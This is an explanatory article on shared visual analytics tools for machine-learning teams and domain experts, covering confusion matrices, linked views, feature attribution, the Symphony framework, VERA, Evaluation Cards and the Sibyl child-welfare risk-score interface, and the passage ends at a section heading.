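# Collaborative visual analytics for machine-learning teams, and whether shared model views help domain experts oversee AI

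## What is a shared model view, and who is it for?

Visual analytics is analysis in which a person reasons with interactive charts linked to automated computation. The person selects or filters something on the screen, the software recalculates and redraws, and the person looks again. The field got its first research agenda in the early 2000s, when American intelligence agencies had far more data than their analysts could read. One branch, which researchers call VIS4ML (visualization for machine learning), builds visualization tools for developing, understanding and improving machine-learning models. These models are programs that learn from past examples how to predict new cases, and what they learn is often stored in a mass of numbers that nobody can read directly.

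A shared model view is an interactive visualization of a model's data, behaviour or outputs that people in different roles use. Some are ML practitioners, such as data scientists and engineers, who build, test or maintain models. Others are domain experts, such as doctors or credit-risk officers, who know the subject of the predictions but may not know any machine learning. The hope is that domain experts will use the view to notice problems and practitioners will use it to see what to do about them.

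People building a model need different visualizations from people using one. An engineer choosing between two versions of a model wants to compare their errors over thousands of past cases, and may have days to do it, while a loan officer reviewing an application needs to decide right away whether to believe a single score. VIS4ML has mostly served the engineer. In *Understanding How Humans Inject Knowledge into Machine Learning Workflows through Visual Analytics*, Xing, Beaucamp and colleagues (2026) coded 184 papers from the main visualization conference, IEEE VIS, over the decade to 2025. Of these, 64.1% dealt with developing models, 20.1% with deployed models and 15.8% with both. The count leaves out papers that use a model and charts together to solve a domain problem without working on the model itself, so it probably understates how often people outside engineering see such charts.

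### One credit model, five displays

Suppose a bank wants a model to predict which loan applicants will fail to repay. The engineer tests it on 10,000 past loans whose outcome the bank knows, and the model gets 9,000 of them right. The bank asked for accuracy, so the engineer is satisfied. The risk officer has read through some of the refusals and is not satisfied, because too many of the refused applicants are retired people with spotless records.

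A **confusion matrix** is a table that sets what the model predicted against what happened.

| | Borrower repaid | Borrower defaulted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model would approve | 8,200 | 400 |
| Model would refuse | 600 | 800 |

The table shows which kinds of mistake the model makes and how many of each. Readers can calculate two common ratios from it. Precision is here the share of refusals that were right (800 of 1,400), and recall is the share of defaulters the model caught (800 of 1,200). The table can mislead because it combines everyone's results and doesn't break them down by age. It also covers only people the bank lent to, because nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

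**Linked views** are several charts of the same data in which a selection or filter made in one applies to all. With a bar chart of ages beside the matrix, the officer can select everyone over 65, and the matrix recalculates for those 1,000 people. Of the 920 who repaid, the model would have refused 230, or one in four. Among younger borrowers who repaid, it would have refused 370 of 7,880, or about one in twenty. The bank could not defend this pattern to a customer or a regulator. Such operations are common in the field: Xing and colleagues found selection in 90.2% of papers and filtering in 58.7%. The officer can use them to answer the question "for whom?", but a person who slices the data often enough will find some small group that looks badly treated by chance. Two wrong refusals among six borrowers in one village, for example, would be very weak evidence of unfair treatment.

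The bank holds sixty facts about each applicant, but a flat plot has only two axes. In a **two-dimensional projection**, an algorithm places each applicant as a dot on a scatter plot and tries to keep similar applicants close together. The plot shows which applicants resemble one another, including in ways nobody thought to select for. For example, retired applicants might appear in the same clump as unemployed thirty-year-olds. But a flat plot generally can't preserve all the distances between points that have sixty coordinates. Depending on the method and its settings, it may exaggerate the gap between two clumps or split one group in half, and its axes often have no clear meaning.

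**Feature attribution** scores how much each input contributed to one prediction. When the model refuses a retired applicant, nearly all of the score goes to the number of salary payments into the account over the past year. The officer immediately sees the problem, which is that the bank's records do not count a pension as salary. The engineer had seen only a column with many zeros that predicted default fairly well. Age gets no score because it was not an input, and a reader who looked for it in the list would wrongly conclude that the model treats old and young applicants alike. Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan (2020) also point out in *A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* that when a model is too complex to read, a separate program often produces the explanation, and how faithfully that program describes the model is uncertain.

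A **counterfactual explanation** describes what would have to change in a case for the model to decide differently. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan would have got it with ten salary payments last year. Mohseni and colleagues class this as a "how-to" explanation, whereas feature attribution answers "why" and "why not". Counterfactuals are easy to read, which can make their limits easy to miss. A refusal usually has many counterfactuals, but the software shows only one or a few, and these may be useless to someone who will never draw a salary again. A counterfactual also describes only the model. If ten payments arrived with the label "salary", the decision would change, but the applicant would be no more likely to repay.

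### What each side knows

In this story, the right two people looked at the same charts, and one of them happened to know how the bank codes pensions. Research on real teams suggests that this story is too optimistic.

Real teams also have more than two kinds of member. *How do Data Science Workers Collaborate?* (Zhang, Muller and Wang, 2020) reports a survey of 183 people at IBM that asked about five roles: engineers and analysts, researchers, domain experts, managers, and communicators. Most respondents worked in teams of six or fewer, and many held several roles at once. *Visual Interaction with Deep Learning Models through Collaborative Semantic Inference* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and colleagues, 2019) instead groups people by their relation to the model. Architects devise new kinds of model or adapt existing ones to new domains, trainers apply known models to tasks they know well, and end-users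 work with the results and may not know how the model works.

The trainer in that scheme is a domain expert, but in many companies the person training the model seems not to be one. *Collaboration Challenges in Building ML-Enabled Systems* (Nahar and Lewis, 2021) drew on interviews with 45 practitioners in 28 organisations. In most of these organisations, the team that built the model was not the team that collected, owned and understood the data. One interviewee wished for a week or two with somebody who could explain the data, because without constant contact "you misinterpreted some things and you build on it". The salary column is that kind of mistake, and nobody might have asked the engineer to look for it. The requirements that reached model teams were mostly about accuracy, privacy and security. Only two interviewees from model teams had received a fairness requirement, while nine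 said fairness was not yet a concern for them. The interviews included only two domain experts and are at least five years old, so the numbers may have changed, particularly in regulated businesses like lending.

Domain experts can also know too little about machine learning to say what they need. Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research*, interviewed 26 researchers who build models with charities, hospitals and public agencies. One said these partners "don't know what to ask for" and that the researchers don't know the field well enough to tell them. This lack of knowledge can remain a problem even when experts take part in development. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026), in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, followed a university team for twelve weeks as it built a chatbot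 to advise lecturers on teaching. The teaching experts helped write the criteria for judging the chatbot's answers, but struggled because they knew too little about how such systems work.

Explaining is the obvious remedy, but it is hard work. *How AI Developers Overcome Communication Challenges in a Multidisciplinary Team* (Piorkowski, Park and colleagues, 2021) describes a strategy consultant at IBM who spent two to three days on three slides about precision and recall. The clients understood the two terms better afterwards, but the consultant said this "still didn't really resonate with them in terms of business impact". The clients were used to fixed rules. They would pick out one factor in a case and say that it should always produce a match, and the consultant had to explain why a learned model does not behave like that. The study covered only four people at one company, all on the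 technical side, so its evidence about how the clients responded is second-hand.

Some of the trouble comes from differing aims, which teaching would not resolve. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *How Data Scientists Work Together With Domain Experts in Scientific Collaborations*, interviewed 22 biomedical and data scientists. After seeing a first result, the biomedical scientists wanted to ask a better question, although the data scientists had worked hard to answer the original one. *AI for Scientific Discovery is a Social Problem* (2025) describes a related split, in which domain scientists want a mechanism and machine-learning researchers want predictive performance. It gives the example of a model that predicts rainfall very accurately by overfitting to the seasonal cycles in its training data. Managers, meanwhile, can mistake both groups' exploration for idleness. A speaker quoted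 in *Socio-Technical Anti-Patterns in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2026) complained, "They weren't doing much: looking at data, asking for more data."

This doesn't mean that everyone should learn everything. Mao and colleagues argue that for scientific discovery, it helps if the two groups firmly agree on how to work together but continue to disagree about the content. They also cite an old finding from group psychology that people in meetings tend to discuss what everyone already knows and leave out what only one person knows. A shared chart may prompt the officer to mention what only the officer knows about pensions, or it may give everyone something familiar to discuss, so that pensions never come up.

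### Boundary objects

When data scientists and domain experts communicate well, it is often through someone who knows both fields. Roy, Raghunandan and colleagues looked for these people, whom they call "intellectual bridges", by interviewing 15 data scientists for *How I Met Your Data Science Team*. Two interviewees were the only data scientist on their team and served as the bridge, and they reported little friction. The worst friction was among the ten whose teams had both kinds of expert but no bridge. The other three seldom dealt with domain experts. This pattern is worth taking seriously, but it is not a measurement, because the study covered only one person per team and no domain experts.

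Bridges are scarce, and Roy and colleagues suggest designing tools that could stand in for them. They draw on the boundary object, a concept from the sociologist Susan Leigh Star and the philosopher of biology James Griesemer. A boundary object is an artefact that groups with different knowledge can each use in their own way while referring to the same thing. The bank's matrix for borrowers over 65 would qualify. The engineer reads the 230 wrong refusals as an error rate to reduce, and the officer reads them as complaints and a possible investigation, but both can be sure they mean the same 230 people without sharing a vocabulary.

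Not every picture works as a boundary object, and a list of terms can also serve as one. *Tracing and Visualizing Human-ML/AI Collaborative Processes through Artifacts of Data Work* (Rogers and Crisan, 2023) describes a project to build a visual tool for a company's software team that was developing automated machine learning, in which software carries out steps such as choosing a model. The researchers found that they and the team had no common language for what the system produced, and that they had to supply one before they could design the tool. They drew up a taxonomy of the things that people and software hand to each other, such as goals, datasets and candidate models. This taxonomy became the boundary object, and they based the interactive display on it. By analogy, the bank's two experts may need to agree on what counts as a "wrong refusal" before a chart of wrong refusals can help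 them.

### Same place, same time

Researchers who study computer-supported teamwork sort it by whether people are in the same place and whether they work at the same time. For the bank the four combinations might look like this:

| | Same time | Different times |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Same place** | Engineer and officer filter the charts together on a meeting-room screen | A wall display in the credit office, where the morning shift leaves notes for the afternoon shift |
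| **Different places** | A video call in which the engineer shares the screen and the officer says what to select | The officer saves a filtered view with a comment, and the engineer opens it the next day in another city |

The right-hand column is harder to design for because nobody is there to explain what a chart means. Seven of the 15 data scientists interviewed by Roy and colleagues went through their working documents with others in live meetings, even though the software allowed people to open them alone. One interviewee sent read-only copies, which could be viewed but not explored, to colleagues who did not write code. Comments and marks that people added to slides during meetings rarely got back to the analysis they were about.

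### Understanding, improving, overseeing

People who praise a shared view may mean that it helps with understanding, improving or overseeing the model. At the bank, *understanding* the model means finding out that it refuses pensioners because they have no salary. *Improving* it means adding pension income to the data, retraining, and checking that wrong refusals have fallen from 230. *Overseeing* it means that somebody watches the live decisions after the launch, notices new kinds of error, and has the authority to stop the model.

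Understanding a model, improving it and changing its decisions can each happen without the others. An engineer can improve a model with more data without learning why it failed. A risk officer can understand why the model rejects pensioners but have no power to change its decisions. Gehrmann and colleagues make part of this distinction in their account of interfaces, separating views that help a person understand a model or its decisions from views that let the person shape them. They argue that shaping requires designers to build the model and the interface together, so that the model has parts a user can control.

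The published systems show a similar split. In the survey by Xing and colleagues, 60.3% of papers reported that users took concrete action on the model or its data through the tool, and another 12.5% reported such actions outside it. A further 12% only envisaged an action, and 15.2% described none, mostly because the system was meant only to support understanding. The survey notes that it is unclear how a user would turn that understanding into a better model. These figures concern model improvement and do not show whether anyone monitored a model once it was making decisions.

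A shared view can also serve a fourth purpose, which is to win acceptance for a system. One researcher interviewed by Majumdar and colleagues had built an elaborate interface because a partner organisation was unsure what the system would do and wanted control over it. Once the partner's staff had used the system and trusted its output, they no longer needed the interface. The researcher still thought it worth building, because without it the partner would never have deployed the system. But the interface was poorly timed for oversight, since the partner's interest in control faded just as there was a live system to watch.

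## How can one set of views serve engineers and non-engineers?

The bank's engineer probably works in a computational notebook, a document that mixes program code with the tables and charts it produces. The risk officer works in a web browser and a spreadsheet. If the engineer pastes a chart from the notebook into a slide, the officer can look at it but can't filter it by age. *Symphony* (Bäuerle, Cabrera and colleagues, 2022) describes a framework, built at Apple to solve this problem, for making charts that stay interactive both in a notebook and on a web page.

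### Why people ignored the tools they had

They began with seven interviews with nine people at Apple, including engineers, designers, researchers and testers. All nine thought interactive views of data and models would help them build better products, but they mostly relied on charts they had made by hand for one analysis. One said, "right now, we basically have no tools". Another checked a set of icons by looking through the folder in a file explorer.

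Part of the trouble was that many tools accept data only in their own format, so users have to convert and export it before they see anything. One interviewee would not adopt a tool straight away if this took more than five or ten minutes. Five of the nine interviewees said they didn't use the tools because these weren't available where they worked. Findings were also hard to share. Designers often had no access to data or model results, and one interviewee complained of being "often not invited to the table until things go wrong".

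Existing tools each solved part of this problem. Written documentation, such as a model card (a short standard description of a model and its intended use), is easy to share, but someone has to update it by hand and readers can't explore anything. Dashboards allow exploration but run in a separate system that people have to learn. Notebook widgets sit beside the engineer's code but usually don't work outside the notebook.

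### Four goals

Bäuerle and colleagues drew four design goals from the interviews, and each one corresponds to a part of the system.

| Goal | Complaint behind it | Part of Symphony that serves it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Views reflect the current data and model | Documents go out of date | Charts read a table straight from the notebook, and a script can rebuild the web page when the data change |
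| Views suit the task | Standard charts can't show video, audio or 3D data | Separate chart components, to which developers can add their own |
| Readers can explore | A fixed picture answers only its author's questions | Filters, groups and selections that apply to every chart |
| Views are reusable | Each tool works in one environment | Wrappers that run the same component in a notebook or on a web page |

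All four are about access, and none is about whether non-engineers understand what is on the screen. It makes sense to start with access, since people have to open a chart before they can understand it, but that leaves the harder problem of understanding for later.

### How Symphony works

Symphony starts from a metadata table with one row per instance, meaning one image, one sound clip or one loan application. The columns hold whatever the team has recorded about it, such as its label or the model's prediction. The raw files stay where they are, and Symphony fetches one when a chart needs to show it. For four icons the table might look like this (the rows are invented):

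| Icon | Set | Label | Look-alike group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gear 1 | Training | Settings | 12 |
| Gear 2 | Test | Settings | 12 |
| Arrow | Training | Back | none |
| Heart | Test | Favourite | none |

A component is a small program that displays this table in one way. One component makes bar charts of the columns, another makes a confusion matrix, and another lists the images.

Symphony links the components through a shared state, a record of what the user has filtered, grouped and selected. When someone selects six icons in a scatter plot, the plot changes the shared state, and Symphony then updates every other component to match. The same six icons stand out in the image list and the confusion matrix, although the components aren't directly connected. Users can also change the state from a toolbar or, in a notebook, with a line of code. Code can also read the state, so an engineer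 can select a clump of odd cases with the mouse and then retrieve them as an ordinary Python list.

Wrappers make the components available where people work. The notebook wrapper takes the engineer's table unchanged and shows the components inside the notebook. The web wrapper exports the components the engineer chooses to a web page. Any file server can host the page because it doesn't need a separate program running on the server.

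On the web page, Symphony also saves the state in the page's address. Suppose the officer filters the loans down to the 230 wrong refusals among borrowers over 65, then emails the address to the engineer. The engineer opens it, sees the same charts with the same filter, and can load that state into a notebook to continue in code. This helps colleagues who work in different places at different times, for whom collaboration is hard.

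The first design goal has a drawback, because a saved filter is an instruction whose result depends on the table. If the bank has since rebuilt the page with another month of loans, the officer's 230 wrong refusals may have become 241, and the two of them could spend a while working out why their numbers differ. A view that updates with the data won't reliably preserve a particular finding unless somebody also keeps a copy of the old data.

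### Ten design sessions and three teams

After building a prototype, the researchers held ten design sessions with 31 people in all. They spent the first half of each session demonstrating Symphony on a mock dataset. In the second half, participants described their own work and what they would need before they could use Symphony. Their requests were mostly technical. Teams that did not work with images wanted to see other kinds of data, so the researchers added audio. Large datasets took too long to load, so the researchers split the lists into pages. Teams whose data changed often wanted automatically generated reports. The researchers eventually built 11 components, ranging from plain text and maps to an analysis of how fairly a model treats overlapping subgroups.

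Three of these teams then each spent an hour trying Symphony on their own data. In each session, one member explored the data in a notebook, exported a web page and continued there. The researchers then asked the team for comments.

The first team assembled and labelled image and video datasets. Its member found a couple of labelling errors that the team had suspected but had been unable to confirm, and thought the map would be very useful in reports to managers or policymakers. The same person wasn't sure at first what the two-dimensional projection showed and said it "would need some introduction". A policymaker who received the page without an explanation would presumably find the projection even harder to understand. The team's main obstacle to using Symphony directly was that its image files were often too large to copy and not stored anywhere a web page could access.

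People do not always want linked views. Another team, which taught machine learning to engineers, liked the idea of giving each student a page to explore but also wanted to be able to unlink the charts and experiment with them one at a time.

### The duplicate icons

The most striking discovery came from the remaining team, which used machine learning to make software more accessible and had a large collection of icon screenshots. The participant expected duplicates because the team collected its icons automatically. But the team also had procedures to stop copies of the same icon from appearing in both the training data, which the model learns from, and the test data, which the team uses to evaluate it.

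Symphony's duplicates component looks for copies in two steps. A neural network first turns each image into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, in which similar images should get similar numbers. The component then searches for images whose lists point in nearly the same direction. For two lists *a* and *b*, the measure is

cosine distance = 1 − (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

where *a* · *b* multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the results, and |*a*| and |*b*| are their lengths as arrows in space. The distance is zero when the lists point the same way. The results are only candidates, because two different icons that the network can't tell apart will also come out close to zero, and so a person has to look at them.

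The participant looked and found many real duplicates. They then grouped the icons by training and test set and saw that a significant number of the duplicates appeared in both, so the team's procedures had failed. The participant said they "were cheating", and selected the copies to delete from the test set later with a line of code.

"Cheating" is a fair word. A test score is supposed to estimate how well the model will do on cases it has never met. If an icon is also in the training data, the model may get it right because it has memorised that icon, and the team learns nothing about new ones. Say there are 1,000 test icons, of which 200 are copies of training icons, and the model gets 98% of the copies right but only 80% of the others. It scores 196 + 640 = 836 out of 1,000. The team reports 83.6%, and users get 80%. More generally,

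reported score = score on new cases + share of copies × (score on copies − score on new cases)

so the inflation depends both on how many copies there are and on how much better the model does on them.

This measurement is easy to get wrong because the copied cases may simply be easy ones. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) covers models that classify malicious software from pictures of its code. The researchers compared copied and uncopied test images after adjusting for the mix of software families in each group. They also checked whether removing duplicates lowers scores only because the model has less to learn from. This did not explain the drop, since putting duplicates back into the training data while keeping the test data clean did not restore the old score.

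The overlap between training and test images varies a lot between datasets. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) lists published estimates from under 1% to 21.5%, and adds that the developers who made such estimates often concluded that the effect on their results was minimal. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many icons were duplicated or what the score was after the duplicates were removed, so the Apple team's original score could have been badly wrong or only slightly wrong.

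An engineer who knew nothing about accessibility and had never seen the icons before could have made this discovery, but finding the bank's pension problem required someone who knew the bank's records.

### Did anyone test the sharing?

Bäuerle and colleagues argue that Symphony's interfaces act as boundary objects for engineers, designers and product managers. Their case studies give this little support, because they are mainly about one person exploring data on a web page that the same person exported. They don't test what matters most for the claim, which is whether a designer or a manager can make sense of the page alone. Participants did say they would like to share findings this way. That is encouraging, but Symphony's makers were on the call, which tends to make feedback more positive.

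The participants were also closer to the engineer than to the risk officer. All of them worked at Apple, where the researchers recruited them through internal channels. Bäuerle and colleagues use "ML practitioner" broadly enough to include domain experts and product managers, and they don't break the 31 people in the design sessions down by role. But the people they describe mostly build, test, design or teach machine-learning products, and none is an outsider whose only stake is in whether the model's decisions are right.

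The researchers also did the preparation themselves, sending each team a notebook before its case study that already imported the team's data and displayed suitable components. Interviewees gave preparation as one of the main reasons they ignored other tools, so the case studies don't show whether a busy team would get Symphony running within the ten minutes it was willing to spend. Bäuerle and colleagues acknowledge that the framework also gives users no guidance on which component suits which task.

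Finally, the case studies had no comparison group, as is common in this field. A short script that searches for near-identical images might have found the same icons, and so might someone who set aside an hour to look at the data with any tool. The duplicates were real and the team's own procedures had missed them, so the discovery is good evidence that Symphony can help an engineer find a mistake. It is only weak evidence that Symphony helps an engineer and a non-engineer find one together.

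### One view for everyone, or one for each role?

Symphony offers everyone the same components and lets each page's author decide which to include. The teams liked being able to leave things out. The dataset team wanted different pages for different audiences, and the education team spoke of "graphing the relevant, and hiding the irrelevant". But the author may not know what is relevant. The bank's engineer, for example, might easily drop the salary column from the officer's page because it looks uninteresting.

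Sharing views across roles was a fairly new aim. Four years earlier, *Manifold* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) described a tool for comparing models, developed with Uber. Its goals include finding cases that one model gets right and another gets wrong, seeing which inputs distinguish two groups of cases, and using these findings to improve the next version. These are all an engineer's goals. The "domain experts" whose needs guided the design were machine-learning researchers and developers, and the experts consulted for other visualization papers may be too.

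In *The Human-Data-Model Interaction Canvas for Visual Analytics*, Bernard (2025) proposes a planning sheet for designers of visual analytics systems. It treats humans, data and models as three participants and lists what each contributes and gains. Bernard wants outsiders to be able to follow the sheet's vocabulary, and wants designers to pay more attention to externalization, which the earlier Symphony system mostly lacks. Externalization means putting an expert's knowledge into a form that other people or a program can use.

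Bernard's example is a system at BMW that analyses sound recordings of electric engines. Engineers sort the faults into categories and note the likely causes, and their labels go back into the data for later analyses. In Symphony, a reader can filter, group and select, and a page's creator can add text. But if the officer notices that pensions don't count as salary, the page has no obvious place to record that, so the officer will probably put it in an email. Symphony's goals cover how information gets from the model to people, and the canvas also covers how people's knowledge gets back. Bernard acknowledges that there is no empirical evidence yet that the canvas is useful, so it is best treated as a checklist for spotting what a design has left out.

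Other designers have given each group its own view of the same material. *Marcelle* (Françoise, Caramiaux and Sanchez, 2021) presents a toolkit with one dashboard for the machine-learning expert and another for the domain expert, both connected to a single pipeline of data and models. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) separates the groups less, with a website that gathers published test results for thousands of AI models and shows the same records in two modes. If a developer has not reported how it set up a test, the research mode lists the missing settings by name, while the summary mode shows the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." A policymaker and an engineer can therefore read different words and know they are discussing the same score. Reuel and colleagues based the design partly on interviews with 12 technical and policy people,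 some of whom praised the result, but they have not yet tested its usability systematically.

*VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard at BNP Paribas for the managers and compliance staff who decide whether the bank may use a language model, most of whom are not engineers. Before the dashboard, an engineer would run the tests and bring a summary slide to the meeting. In one review, somebody asked what a score of 0.50 for whether a model discloses that it is an AI was based on, and someone had to search a 209-line log to find the ten responses that had produced it.

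Some of the six requirements for VERA seem to respond to that meeting. Non-specialists must be able to run a test and read the result without writing code, and they must be able to open any score to see the tests behind it. Each piece of evidence must identify the test run that produced it, which addresses the problem of findings that change when the data change. Views must differ by role, so VERA has separate ones for responsible-AI, cybersecurity and data-science reviewers. Staff must also be able to change the list of requirements without changing the code, and everything must run on the bank's own machines.

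VERA, unlike Symphony, was tested against an alternative. Ten people answered six factual questions about a model's test results from the raw files, and then six matched questions using the dashboard. The average time fell from 56 seconds to 30, and the answers were more often correct. Everyone used the files first, though, so some of the gain may be from practice. Most participants were also research staff rather than the compliance reviewers VERA is for, and raw log files are a weak baseline. Quériaux and colleagues also found that simplifying the results by combining several tests into one score per requirement made it harder for readers to tell how much the tests had covered.

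### What teams use now

Symphony doesn't seem to have caught on outside Apple. Its public code repository, Apple's *Symphony* (2023), dates from late July 2023, and by January 2025 it had not changed since mid-August 2023. It had 62 stars, which are roughly bookmarks from other programmers, and that is very few for a tool from such a large company. Apple's own teams may have used it more. *Dataset and Network Introspection ToolKit (DNIKit)*, by Welsh, Koski and colleagues, presents a companion toolkit that finds duplicates and unusual cases and uses Symphony to display the results in dataset reports.

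Two of Symphony's designers later worked on *Embedding Atlas* (Ren, Hohman and colleagues, 2025), a loose successor that focuses on an old complaint, the work of preparing data. A user can drag a file into the browser without converting it to a special format, and the software arranges the items on a map and draws linked charts beside it. Like Symphony, it runs in notebooks and web pages, and it can display four million points smoothly on a laptop. But none of its eight listed features helps users pass a finding to someone in another role, and the designers have not yet run a user study.

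Engineers often share results with each other through an experiment tracker, which records every training run and plots how the model improves. *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025) describes three (Weights & Biases, TensorBoard and MLflow) and recommends Weights & Biases particularly for teams that want to share results. These tools are good for finding out which run went best, but a risk officer would get little from them.

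Software for testing finished models comes somewhat closer to what the officer needs. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (2026) found that 45.6% of the packages it examined could build interactive dashboards and 40.4% could break results down by subgroup. In most of them, the officer's question about borrowers over 65 would therefore probably need extra programming. Only 8.8% could raise an alert when results got worse.

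In practice, teams improvise more than a list of products suggests. The engineers interviewed for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) used trackers alongside their own scripts and printed messages, and one preferred to ask ChatGPT to write the analysis code. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, many of whom relied on informal "vibe checks". Some collected plenty of results but didn't know what to fix because they couldn't work out which part of the product had caused a failure. Putting those results on a shared page would let more people see the failure but wouldn't show them its cause.

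Building a new Symphony component required someone who could program for the web, which Bäuerle and colleagues listed as a limitation. Coding agents can now do some of that programming. *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code* describes data scientists who know "very little JavaScript and TypeScript" but have the company's coding agent build whole dashboards for examining models, one of them 5,000 lines long. The team reuses these dashboards in later evaluations, whereas it used to write notebooks and throw them away. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* also reports that 27% of the work its employees do with Claude is work they would otherwise not have done, and gives interactive data dashboards as an example. Anthropic sells the product, so it has a reason to pick flattering cases, but it is plausible that a custom view now takes far less work to build than it did in 2022.

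This improves access but may make sharing harder. The officer and the engineer could each ask an agent for a page of wrong refusals and have it the same day. The two pages might count wrong refusals differently without either person noticing, especially since Anthropic's data scientists don't need to understand the code behind their dashboards. In Symphony, everyone's charts at least drew on the same table.

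Teams that rent a shared view from another company also depend on that company to keep it running. Neptune (2025), which ran an online experiment tracker, announced in December 2025 that it would shut down its hosted service on 5 March 2026 and permanently delete any customer data still on it, which gave customers three months to export their records. OpenAI (2025) was buying Neptune for its tools, which OpenAI's researchers used to compare thousands of training runs, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Buys Polish Startup Neptune to Improve AI Modeling* (2025) reported that OpenAI would keep the tools for its own use. Links to hosted Neptune charts in old emails or reports would have stopped working on the day of the shutdown, whereas a team that had exported a Symphony page could have kept it on its own server.

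## How is a model put into terms a domain expert can judge?

A risk officer who can open an engineer's charts may still not understand them, because engineers usually transform data before giving it to a model, and explanations of the model then describe the transformed data. *The Need for Interpretable Features* (Zytek, Arnaldo and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with public data about patches of forest. Scaling replaces each measurement with its distance from the average in standard deviations, so an elevation of 3,179 metres becomes 0.784. One-hot encoding replaces the name of a wilderness area with four true-or-false columns, one for each area. Another technique combines many columns into values like −1.965, which don't correspond to anything a forester could measure.

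A feature attribution can correctly measure how much each of these columns contributed to a prediction and still mean nothing to the forester. Zytek and colleagues built or explained models in five fields, including child welfare, heart surgery and satellite monitoring, and confusion about the inputs was a major obstacle in all five. A simpler kind of model doesn't solve this problem, because its inputs can be unreadable too.

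### A risk score for child-welfare screeners

Child-welfare call screeners in the United States decide which reports of suspected abuse or neglect the authorities should investigate. Dismissing a real case may leave a child in danger, and investigating a false one can do a family lasting harm. For *Sibyl*, Zytek, Liu and colleagues (2021) worked for about a year with 19 social workers and supervisors in a Colorado county that was introducing a risk score from 1 to 20. The score reflected how likely the authorities were to remove the child from home within two years. It came from a linear regression, one of the simplest kinds of model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, but this one had 461 inputs.

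The researchers first spent two days watching screeners work without the score. A team took five to ten minutes over a case and spent much of that time weighing what screeners call risk factors against protective factors. The researchers later split the 19 screeners into three teams and had each team decide seven to nine real past cases with the score visible.

All three teams had reservations about the score. They tended to ignore it when it contradicted their intuition, and they had no good way to settle the disagreement. Sometimes they guessed at a reason for the score, and one team went back to a family's history because the number was so high. They were also unsure what the score meant. One team said it didn't know "enough of what the score means to know how to accurately use it", and worried that some people would look only at the number and stop thinking critically. A better display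 could clearly help teams understand the score. It is less certain whether it should make them trust the score more, since they are right to ignore a score that is wrong.

In response, the researchers designed Sibyl, a set of five views. They showed drafts to the screeners, revised them, and then tested four of the five views with 13 screeners. Each screener was asked to decide seven cases, which combined real but anonymised descriptions of the suspected abuse with artificial data for the model's inputs. The screeners completed 73 case analyses and said after each one which views had helped.

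| View | What it showed | What screeners said about the draft | Found helpful by screeners |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Case-Specific Details | The factors that raised or lowered this child's score, with a bar for the size of each | The most interesting view; they wanted risk and protective factors side by side | 91.8% of case analyses |
| Factor Distributions | What past children with a given score had in common, and how many of them the authorities removed from home | Too much to read during a decision, but useful for training | 20.5% |
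| Sandbox | How the score would change if some facts were different | People might take it for advice or for cause and effect; useful to supervisors reviewing decisions | 16.4% |
| Factor Importance | How much each factor matters to the model in general | Too much to read during a decision, but useful for training | Never |
| Similar Cases | Timelines of past cases with similar facts | Could bias decisions | Not tested |

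People saw the Case-Specific Details screen first, which gave it an advantage, but that probably doesn't explain such a large gap. It was also the view closest to what screeners already did. They had a few minutes to think about a particular child, so a general explanation of the model was of little use to them at that moment. The ratings don't show that any view led to better decisions. Zytek and colleagues didn't measure this, and because the data was artificial, there were no real outcomes to compare decisions with.

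### Merging the columns

Even the favourite view needed a lot of translation. To an engineer, a "positive contribution" raises the score, but a screener would take it for good news, so Sibyl labels factors as risk or protective. It also says "child does not have siblings" instead of "Child has siblings: false". The first version listed over 400 factors, many of which had almost no effect on the score, and the final one shows ten unless the user asks for more.

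The hardest confusion to fix came from inputs that encode the same fact more than once. The model received a child's age as a number and again as a set of yes-or-no columns for age bands. One band could contribute a lot to the score while the number contributed nothing, which looked like a contradiction. In the Sandbox, a user could also change the age without changing the band, creating a child listed as both six years old and under one. The researchers solved this by merging the columns into one factor and adding up their contributions.

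An invented example shows how this works. Suppose the model has three columns for who made the referral, and this one came from a school. Sibyl calculates contributions with SHAP, a feature-attribution method based on game theory. For a linear model, SHAP usually comes down to

contribution = weight × (value in this case − average value)

| Column | Value in this case | Average value | Weight | Contribution |
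| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Referred by a school | 1 | 0.5 | +0.20 | +0.10 |
| Referred by a neighbour | 0 | 0.2 | −0.25 | +0.05 |
| Referred by a relative | 0 | 0.1 | +0.20 | −0.02 |

The screener sees one line, "referred by a school, +0.13". This is easier to read than the three rows and arguably makes more sense, because a screener reading the three rows would reasonably wonder why a neighbour who had nothing to do with the case had raised the score. The merged number means that a school referral scores 0.13 higher than the average referral, all else being equal.

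But the screener can no longer see where the +0.05 came from. The model gives lower scores to reports from neighbours, and this child's score is a little above average partly because no neighbour made the report. A screener who thinks neighbours are often right would want to know about that rule, but it would become obvious only when a neighbour called and the line showed −0.32. Merging can also hide bad data. If a clerk had ticked two sources, or none, the mistake would be visible in the separate columns but might not be in the single line.

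These losses are fairly small because the three columns record one fact. Merging different facts is much more dangerous. In their paper on features, Zytek and colleagues imagine a model that predicts reoffending and raises the risk for black defendants. A developer could fold race into a broad category called "socioeconomic factors". If race added 0.20 to someone's score and a steady job subtracted 0.19, the display would show +0.01. That sum would be correct, as in the referral example, but nobody reading it would suspect that race mattered.

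Translating a model for domain experts can also mean giving them a way back to the original data, which they already know how to judge. Zytek and colleagues found that heart surgeons often got more from a patient's full pulse recording than from the average the model used. Security analysts preferred the original network logs to the statistics computed from them, because they had to investigate particular web addresses. Satellite engineers wanted to know which readings were real and which ones software had filled in.

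### Presenting a whole model

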